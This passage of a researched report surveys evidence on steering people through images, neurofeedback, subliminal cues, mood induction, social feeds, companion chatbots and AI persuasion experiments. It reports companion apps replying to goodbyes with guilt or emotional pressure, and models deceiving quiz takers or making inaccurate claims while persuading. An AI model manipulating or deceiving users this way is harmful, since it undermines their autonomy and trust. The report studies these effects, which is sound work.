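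So the images had a clear appearance to people that the networks failed to capture. Reznik and colleagues chose the images to expose disagreement, so the figures would be higher for ordinary photographs. But a planner that searches for extreme images does something similar, so it risks the covariate shift described earlier.

### Driving chosen neurons and brain areas

Some researchers target brain activity directly instead of relying on what people report. They record how neurons respond to many pictures, fit an artificial neural network that predicts those responses, and search for a picture that the network predicts will produce the activity they want. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used this method in monkeys to target V4, an area in the middle stages of visual processing. They tried to push single recording sites beyond the highest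 rate that natural pictures produced, and to make one site highly active while its neighbours stayed quiet. They described their control as unprecedented but "not yet perfect".

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) targeted a later stage of visual processing, the inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects. They altered ordinary photographs instead of creating new images. On the first day, they recorded from about ten sites in a monkey's brain while the monkey looked at more than 10,000 pictures. Overnight, they fitted a robust network to those recordings and used it to design alterations. The next day, they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs.

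The alterations were nearly invisible to a human eye, but some had large effects. One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second in response to the original photographs, and 514 times a second on average when the alterations targeted it. Across the main experiments with three monkeys, the average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations, compared with a normal range of about 4 for a site. For a single picture, the intended shift was 2.6 times as large as the unintended change in other directions. The network had predicted stronger effects and less unintended change than the researchers measured.

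Three obstacles remain before this result could lead to glasses that steer their wearer. First, the researchers needed electrodes in the monkey's brain to fit the network, although the monkey only had to look at the finished pictures. Second, they had to compute a new alteration for every photograph, because their model predicted that no single alteration would work on all of them. Outside the laboratory, a planner would have to predict where a person was about to look and compute the alteration in time. Third, the researchers controlled only about ten sites in a region with roughly 10 million neurons.

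Work on human brains relies mainly on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and averages over very large numbers of neurons. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes models of human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The researchers fitted the models to existing scans and tested alterations on the models, and they note that the effect on real brain responses is unknown. The underlying models are improving. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which robust networks gave stronger control over neurons than ordinary ones. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger language models matched the brain more closely.

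Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used fMRI to measure people's brain responses to 1,000 varied sentences. They used a GPT language model to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal parts of the brain. They then searched for new sentences that should produce an especially strong or weak response, and both kinds worked as predicted in people whose data they had not used to fit the model.

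Much of the difference came down to how well formed a sentence was and how surprising its words were. Surprisal has a simple definition:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of one in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. A post on Springer Nature's research community site about the study gives an example of a sentence that strongly activates the language network, "I'm progressive and you fall right". The words are ordinary and it almost sounds like something a person would say, but the reader has to struggle to find a meaning.

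### From brain activity to action

Activity in the language network shows that the brain is processing words, but not that the person will act on them. "Raise your left arm" activates the same language areas whether or not the person obeys. Their response depends on other parts of the brain, and on what they want, remember and think of the speaker.

Strong activity in a visual area need not change what someone sees. Gaziv and colleagues' pictures strongly drove neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex but looked almost unchanged to the researchers, who suggest that many different patterns of activity there may accompany much the same experience. They did not test whether the monkeys saw or did anything differently.

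Activity in a visual area of the brain can change a decision under the right conditions. In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (1990), Salzman, Britten and Newsome trained monkeys to report which way a cloud of dots was moving. When the researchers used a weak electric current to stimulate neurons that respond to one direction, the monkeys reported that direction more often. The current could bias this report only because the monkeys had already learned, for rewards, to turn what they saw into a particular response. A picture that produced the same activity might bias the same report, but it would not let the planner produce any action they chose. Whether someone could set a whole brain to any chosen state is a separate question, which the report discusses under full control.

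Certain flashing lights and patterns can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, which is one well-established case of a purely visual sequence causing involuntary movement. In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent 685 people in Japan to hospital, most of them children. Only about a quarter of those who had a seizure during the cartoon had had one before, so a person can be susceptible without knowing it. The review *Photic- and Pattern-induced Seizures* (Fisher, Harding and colleagues, 2005) estimates that about 1 person in 10,000 has seizures in response to light, rising to 1 in 4,000 between the ages of 5 and 24.

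Attackers have used this weakness to target individuals. In 2016, a man sent a flashing image on Twitter to Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist who had written about his epilepsy, and Eichenwald had a seizure. In 2023, Britain made it a crime to send flashing images with the intent to harm people with epilepsy. Flashing images have a stronger effect on the body than any other stimulus in this section, but they work only on a small group of people whose brains respond abnormally to light. They also cause a seizure rather than an action the sender could specify.

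### Rewarding brain patterns that people are unaware of

Decoded neurofeedback combines brain scanning with the kind of reinforcement described earlier. Instead of waiting for a person to press a lever, the experimenter waits for a particular pattern of brain activity and rewards that. Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues introduced the method in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (2011). It had three stages:

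1. Volunteers looked at striped patterns tilted at three different angles while a scanner recorded activity in the early visual areas of the brain. A program learned to tell from the activity which angle they were seeing.
2. Over the next several days in the scanner, they saw no tilted stripes. The researchers asked them to use whatever mental effort they liked to make a disc on the screen bigger. The disc grew when their brain activity resembled the pattern for one of the angles, and a bigger disc earned them more money.
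3. Afterwards, they had become better at recognising stripes at that angle, but not at the other two.

The volunteers did not know what the disc represented, and when the researchers asked them to guess which angle had earned them money, they did no better than chance. This is shaping applied to brain activity, which varies by itself from moment to moment. Reward makes one of the variations more common.

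Later experiments also changed how people saw colour and how much they liked faces. In *Learning to Associate Orientation with Color in Early Visual Areas* (2016), Amano, Shibata and colleagues rewarded brain activity associated with red while volunteers looked at colourless vertical stripes. The volunteers became more likely to see such stripes as reddish, and the effect remained three to five months later. In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region Led to Opposite Emotional States* (2016), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues rewarded one group for brain activity that usually went with liking a face and another for activity that went with disliking it. The two groups' ratings of faces they had seen during the training moved in opposite directions.

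Some researchers hope to treat phobias this way, without making patients face what they fear. In *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears* (2018), Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues rewarded volunteers for brain activity associated with an animal they were afraid of. The volunteers later had weaker physical reactions to pictures of that animal, but showed little sign of feeling less afraid.

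Decoded neurofeedback has an unusual strength as a way of steering people, because they can't easily resist a goal they don't know about. But a volunteer has to lie still in a scanner for hours on several days and keep trying to earn the reward. The experimenter also needs a program that recognises the target pattern, so the method can only strengthen states that a scanner has already recorded in someone's brain. Most of the experiments had no more than a couple of dozen participants and came from a closely connected group of laboratories. They changed how people saw a pattern or rated a face, but none made anyone carry out an action the experimenter had chosen.

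### Stimuli below awareness

The best-known story about hidden influence dates from 1957, when James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed the messages "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat Popcorn" for 1/3000 of a second each during film screenings in New Jersey. He said that Coca-Cola sales rose by 18% and popcorn sales by 58% over six weeks. The announcement caused a public outcry. Vicary never published the data, and in 1962 he told *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little to be meaningful. Stuart Rogers, who had visited the cinema as a student, recalled in *How a Publicity Blitz Created the Myth of Subliminal Advertising* (1992) that the manager told him no such test had taken place.

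The idea of influencing people with hidden messages persisted after the hoax. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, describes "Dr Becker's Blackbox", a device that played phrases such as "I am honest. I will not steal" to shoppers at an inaudible volume to deter theft. Companies also sold self-help tapes with messages hidden under music or the sound of waves. Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues tested some of these in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991). They gave 237 volunteers tapes meant to improve either memory or self-esteem, but swapped the labels on half of them. After a month of daily listening, the hidden messages had no effect on memory or self-esteem, yet more than a third of the listeners believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

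Psychologists do find effects of unseen words in the laboratory. In subliminal priming, a word appears for a few hundredths of a second, and a jumble of letters or symbols immediately replaces it so that the viewer can't read it. People then respond slightly faster to a related word, such as "nurse" after an unseen "doctor". Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet combined many experiments in *Mechanisms of Masked Priming* (2009) and confirmed that the effect is real. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996), in *Three Cognitive Signatures of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, found that it disappeared if the second word came more than about a tenth of a second after the first.

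Evidence that unseen words can influence what people buy or drink is weaker. In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (2006), Karremans, Stroebe and Claus flashed an iced tea brand's name. Participants exposed to it were more likely to say they would choose that drink over another, but only if they were already thirsty. Like cue-approach training, the hidden word seems to have influenced a choice between things people were already willing to have. In *Warning: You are being primed!* (2013), some of the same researchers found that telling people about the hidden advertisement, a simple form of counter-control, reduced its effect.

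Even these modest results may overstate what happens without awareness. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argued that many experimenters had not checked carefully enough whether participants noticed the stimulus. If some did, their choices are weak evidence of hidden influence. A planner also has little reason to hide its messages, since people generally respond more strongly to words and pictures they can see.

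### The European ban

The European Union has nevertheless made subliminal techniques one of the first targets of its AI Act. The ban in Article 5, mentioned in the first section, has applied since February 2025. It covers subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies only if the system impairs informed choice and leads the person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

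Cohen argued that the 2021 draft of this law aimed at the wrong danger. The draft named only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups vulnerable through age or disability. In Cohen's view, AI adds little to anyone's ability to deliver unseen stimuli. Its power comes from finding the weaknesses of one particular person and adapting to them while that person remains unaware of it. Someone might be easy to influence when tired, anxious or short of money, and belong to no group that the law regards as vulnerable. Cohen cites a Facebook sales document from Australia, leaked in 2017, which described how the company could detect when young users felt stressed or insecure. (Facebook denied that it targeted advertising in this way.)

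Cohen also doubts that a court could decide what counts as subliminal. Psychologists usually define the threshold of perception as the weakest stimulus that a person detects half the time, so people are sometimes conscious of a stimulus at that level and sometimes not. The threshold also varies with age, tiredness and hunger. Cohen sees no clear line between words that people can't see and words that they have been steered away from noticing. For example, an airline's website may select a paid seat for the customer and mention in small print that they can skip the choice. The customer could read the small print but probably won't.

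The final law addresses part of this criticism. It adds manipulative and deceptive techniques, so it covers influence through things people can see, and it applies to systems that have a distorting effect even if nobody intended one. It protects both individuals and groups from having their vulnerabilities exploited, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Someone pressured by a chatbot in the week after a divorce might have to rely on the broader ban on manipulation, and would then have to show that the system impaired their judgement and changed their decision. Experiments establish only average effects, so a court would have to infer that change in an individual case.

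The other danger Cohen describes, the exploitation of human weaknesses, is more plausible than hidden messages, but the evidence for it is also limited. Cohen cites the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues described in the previous section, but their adversary did not have to detect when a particular person was lonely or in debt, or find a message that would exploit this.

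## Changing mood

A few minutes of the right film will make most people sad, whereas designing a picture that makes them slightly more likely to see a cat takes a neural network. Psychologists have spent decades testing ways to induce particular moods in volunteers so that they can study how mood affects memory or judgement.

### Moods made in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, volunteers rate their mood before and after an "induction", a procedure meant to change it. They may watch a death scene or a comedy sketch, listen to several minutes of slow or lively music, or recall a happy or painful event from their own lives. In Velten's procedure, an early open-loop stimulus sequence, they read a series of statements about themselves that grow steadily gloomier or more cheerful.

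These methods have large effects on the moods people report. *The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) combined 874 samples totalling 53,509 people and found an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations. With an effect that size, if one person who had gone through the induction and one who had not were picked at random, the first would report more of the intended mood about 82% of the time. Unpleasant stimuli had stronger effects than pleasant ones.

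*How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2019) combined 45 studies with 6,675 people and found the same pattern for film clips. Compared with neutral clips, unpleasant ones shifted ratings by 1.49 standard deviations and pleasant ones by 1.22. Recalling happy events also raised positive feelings by 0.70 standard deviations and reduced negative ones by 0.92 in eight tests covered by *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation*.

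Some of the reported change in mood may be politeness. A volunteer who has just watched a child cry over a dead parent can guess what the mood questionnaire is for, and may give the expected answer. Psychologists call such cues "demand characteristics". Westermann, Spies and colleagues examined 250 induction effects in *Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures* (1996). The effects tended to be smaller when experimenters hid the purpose of the study or otherwise controlled for guessing. Effects on behaviour were smaller than effects on ratings, but still present. The researchers concluded that guessing explains part of the change in ratings but not all of it. No one has a reliable figure for the size of that part, which probably varies with how obvious the experiment's purpose is.

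Induced moods also fade quickly. In *Duration of the Effect of Good Mood on Helping* (1976), Isen, Clark and Schwartz gave people stationery at home and then had a stranger telephone them, apparently by mistake. The caller claimed to have spent their last coin and asked them to pass on a message. People who had received the gift helped more often than those who had not, but the difference shrank over the next 20 minutes.

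If an induced mood halved in strength every ten minutes, a film that lifted someone's mood by 1.32 standard deviations would leave a lift of 0.17 after half an hour and 0.02 after an hour.

### Hiding posts on Facebook

The best-known attempt to change mood outside the laboratory took place on Facebook in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) described it in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. "Emotional contagion" means catching a feeling from someone else. The experiment changed what 689,003 users saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that Facebook selects for each user.

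For one week, the software hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some posts containing negative words from another. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed. For two comparison groups, the software hid a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers added nothing to anyone's feed, and users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

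Kramer and colleagues counted the emotional words in users' own posts. When the software hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 standard deviations, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. Users in the analysis wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest change was about one fewer positive word for every five people.

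Counting words is also a poor way to measure mood. The software looked for single words, so it would count the "happy" in "I'm not happy" as positive. Kross and colleagues found no link between such counts and reported mood. People may also adjust what they post to fit what others are posting. Someone whose feed is full of complaints might keep quiet about a wonderful holiday without feeling any less pleased about it. Kramer and colleagues argued that people weren't merely copying their friends' words, because hiding friends' negative posts also made people's own posts more positive. But people could also have been posting what seemed appropriate, and the researchers didn't ask any of the users how they felt.

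The clearest change was that users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words. This was proportionally larger than the increase in their negative words, which rose by a few hundredths of a percentage point from about 1.7% of the total. A platform could therefore slightly change what its users do without necessarily changing how they feel.

Kramer and colleagues pointed out that even their smallest effect would correspond to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook, although it would be too small to notice in any one user. The experiment caused an outcry because users did not know about it. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern* that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent or let people opt out.

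### Paying people to leave

Hiding a few posts is a weak intervention, so researchers have also tested the effect of giving up the whole feed. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, recruited before the 2020 US election. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest received $25 to stay off for the first week, so that both groups experienced deactivation. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

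Those who had the long break from Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on the three questions combined. A randomly chosen person from that group would score better than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 51.7% of the time. Leaving Instagram improved scores by 0.041 standard deviations, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. For comparison, they cite an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations from psychological interventions such as mindfulness courses.

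The experiment compared using Facebook with whatever people did instead, which was mostly using other apps on the same phone. It also left out anyone who wouldn't give up their account for $25 a week, perhaps including the people Facebook affected most. And an ordinary feed isn't designed to make people miserable. The small benefit of leaving one therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the effect of a feed designed to lower mood.

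An earlier experiment by two of the same economists and others, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), found a similarly modest benefit of 0.09 standard deviations after four weeks without Facebook. The break had a larger effect on behaviour. Weeks after they could return to Facebook, participants were still using the app about a fifth less than the comparison group.

### Music that responds to the listener

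Some music systems work in a closed loop, responding to the listener's mood ratings, heart rate, breathing or electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. According to *A scoping review of music-based digital therapeutics for stress, anxiety, and depression*, the software can compose music from the signal as it arrives or alter an existing recording.

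In many such systems, listeners do most of the steering themselves, using the music as feedback to learn how to slow their pulse or calm down. *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation* reports that participants could deliberately change the music by recalling emotional memories. The evidence is also limited. According to the review *Music in the loop*, that project tested the music on 11 people and the closed loop on five.

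Breathing is easier to influence without the listener's help. In *Engineering Music to Slow Breathing and Invite Relaxed Physiology*, Leslie and Ghandeharioun (2019) played music that swelled and faded to people who were concentrating on another task. One version pulsed six times a minute, another at 75% of the person's normal breathing rate, and a third followed their breathing as it happened. As breathing slowed, heart rate and sweating also fell. These are signs of physical calm, which a person can have while feeling bored or sad.

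Testing whether closing the loop helps requires comparing a responsive system with an equally personalized one that doesn't respond. *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (Kondoh, Etani and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for chills, the goosebumps or shivers that some people get from music they love. Each participant rated six songs, and a program used the ratings to predict which of 7,225 other songs that person would enjoy. For one playlist, the program also estimated pleasure from an in-ear EEG sensor and updated its predictions after each song. For another, it ignored the EEG.

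Twenty people heard songs chosen with and without EEG updates. They had 10.5 chills on average with the updates and 9.5 without, and rated their pleasure at 69 out of 100 with the updates and 60 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The uncertainty range for the difference in pleasure ran from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of 22, so the sensor may help a good deal or not at all. Earlier in the experiment, simply playing three favourite songs that the participants had chosen themselves had given them 20.7 chills, about twice as many as six songs chosen with the help of EEG.

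A newer system generates music in response to EEG. *MindMelody* (2026) reports that listeners found it more helpful and that its music matched the intended emotion better, but the tests covered only short sessions. None of these experiments shows that a responsive system can hold someone in a chosen mood for a day.

### A month with a chatbot

Chatbots can convey more than music can. Many people already turn to them when they feel low, and they can provide short-term relief. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session than before it, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a comparison group.

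Longer trials have found little lasting benefit. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked 981 people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

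The chatbot's design made only small differences. After adjusting for time spent using it, people who used either voice were less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4 (about a twentieth of a standard deviation). Those given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose freely, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Across the whole group, loneliness fell a little, but people also spent less time with others. Because everyone used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, had caused either change.

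People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The trial randomised the type of chatbot, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, so this doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked more for that reason.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

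At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But people grew more attached as the weeks passed, feeling sadder about conversations ending, especially with the friendlier versions, although much of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also felt less understood over time. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking something and wanting it, which psychologists also describe in gambling. Four weeks of conversation did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health.

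A moderately friendly chatbot was more appealing than the friendliest one, so increasing friendliness eventually backfired. Letting the model remember a person's earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful that person found it. This is evidence against the assumption that having more information about someone automatically gives a system more power over them, though the model was not exploiting what it remembered.

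Other evidence is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, for about a year. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users spent less time with people. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use the app, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

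### Staying without enjoying it

A system can change what someone does without improving their mood. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied one such case in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They noticed that many users say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, so the company can tell when they are about to leave.

The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular companion apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to delay the user, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none. (The paper's summary calls these "real farewells", but a language model played the users.)

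In an experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye. The chatbot's reply depended on which of six groups they were in. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that there was one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
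| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A plea not to leave, because the chatbot existed only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

A single sentence therefore kept people up to 82 seconds longer, or about one standard deviation. The relative increase in messages is very large, but partly because people who got a polite farewell hardly wrote anything. A hint about "one more thing" also invites the reply "What is it?", and anyone who asks has to wait for the answer.

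Participants rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they stayed. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the hint. Anger helped to explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because they wrote a quick objection and left. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go, and in more than 40% they were polite.

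So the planner did not need to put people in a good mood, or even in the same mood, to get the intended action. But that action was small and came during a conversation people were already having. In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app and criticise it to others, a form of counter-control in a commercial setting. These effects were strongest for needy and coercive messages. A company that measured only the extra minute of use after each goodbye could therefore choose messages that drive customers away.

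## Changing opinions through conversation

A chatbot's manipulative goodbye can keep someone in a chat for another minute. Chatbots can also change people's minds to some extent about topics such as immigration or the monarchy, though this takes a longer conversation. Researchers have measured the size of this effect in more than 100,000 conversations.

### How a persuasion experiment works

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which helped to run the experiments, says in *How do AI models persuade?* that the aim was to learn what makes a model persuasive and under what conditions.

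Participants first rated how far they agreed with a political statement, from 0 to 100. They then chatted for 2 to 10 turns with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two turns and still get paid. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

People may answer differently the second time even if nobody has argued with them. If agreement rises from 50 to 62 among people who talked to the model and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the average effect is therefore 10 points, not 12. Researchers usually estimate it with an equation like this one:

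rating after = a + b × (rating before) + τ × (1 if persuaded, 0 if control) + noise

The persuasive effect, τ, is measured in points on the 0 to 100 scale. An effect of 10 means that opinions moved by 10 points on average, not that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five may have moved by 50 while the rest did not move. Including the earlier rating removes much of the variation that comes from people's different starting opinions, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

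### What makes a model persuasive

A model's size mattered less than its training and instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, likely because of differences in post-training. In this stage, developers refine how a model responds after it has learned from a large body of text.

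The researchers also gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies at random. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. More psychological strategies did less well than facts, and two of them did worse than the simple instruction. One was recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and the other was "deep canvassing", which means drawing out the listener's own experiences. But the advantage of facts may depend on the model. In a separate comparison of leading models, the instruction to provide information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT substantially less persuasive.

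To train models for persuasiveness, Hackenburg and colleagues built something close to the closed-loop planner in the first section. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

This added 2.3 points for freely available models. It raised one small model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a far larger model, an older version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. The system picked one reply at a time and did not search through whole conversations, so a planner that looked further ahead might do better.

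Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some tests nine further facts, such as age, gender and political party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's memory of past conversations did not make it more engaging. Neither result rules out larger gains from years of private messages or purchase records, which these models did not have.

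A conversation may already provide most of the tailoring a persuader needs, because a chatbot can answer the objection a person has just raised without knowing their age or political party. Models were 41 to 52% more persuasive in conversation than when they wrote a single 200-word message. But a conversation also contains more text, so the gain can't all be attributed to tailoring.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. That is a large shift for a few minutes of typing. But if the people who disagreed started at an average of 20 on the scale, they would end at about 46, which is still undecided.

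### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of changes, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

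The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one test, the researchers told a model to make up information. It made slightly more false claims than a model given the ordinary information instruction but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims did not predict how persuasive a model was once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. A model told to produce many facts may run out of true ones, and listeners hear the false ones whether or not the argument needed them.

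### Against people paid to persuade

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well AI and people change minds, using a quiz to measure deception as well as agreement. Of the 1,242 people recruited, some answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for being right. Others acted as persuaders and earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. In about half of the pairs, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human persuader.

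People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the correct answer and to 78.0% when a human did. It fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4% when a human did. Claude's deception therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as human deception did.

Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, mainly because people became less willing to follow it when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had stayed highly confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude on 60.5% of later questions, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. This analysis was exploratory, and people who resisted once may have been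 more sceptical from the start. But the result fits the trivia experiment in *Learning to Lie*, where teams lost trust in an assistant as its errors became apparent.

A different model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outperform people overall, although it did when arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues compared it with the human persuaders from the earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to a human or DeepSeek. They suspect that both models benefited from sounding certain, since words such as "completely" and "totally" were associated with greater compliance. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and some of the people it outperformed may not have been trying very hard.

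### Against debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) sought stronger human opponents in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, the four-experiment study that Clark summarised in *Import AI*. The human persuaders in the first three experiments included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. All the persuaders argued for the same ten British policies, such as raising the pension age or keeping the monarchy, in typed conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes.

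| Persuader | Preparation and pay | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | £12 an hour and a small bonus for the best | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, £140 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 points |
| 87 tournament winners | Four days' notice, £24 an hour, the same prizes and a bonus for each conversation | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research, the same prizes and bonuses | 8.3 points |
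| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI | Instructions to provide information | 12.9 points |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. They wrote longer messages and used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The best reached 9.9 points. (Whether history's most gifted persuaders show that much more is possible belongs to the later discussion of full control.)

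The format suited the AI. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a program, and everyone had to type. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start writing before the other person had replied. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career, but canvassers normally work on doorsteps and in the street, where they can use a smile or a tone of voice. The results establish that AI is better at persuading strangers by text, and much of its persuasion would take place that way.

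The fourth experiment measured an action instead of an opinion. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence.

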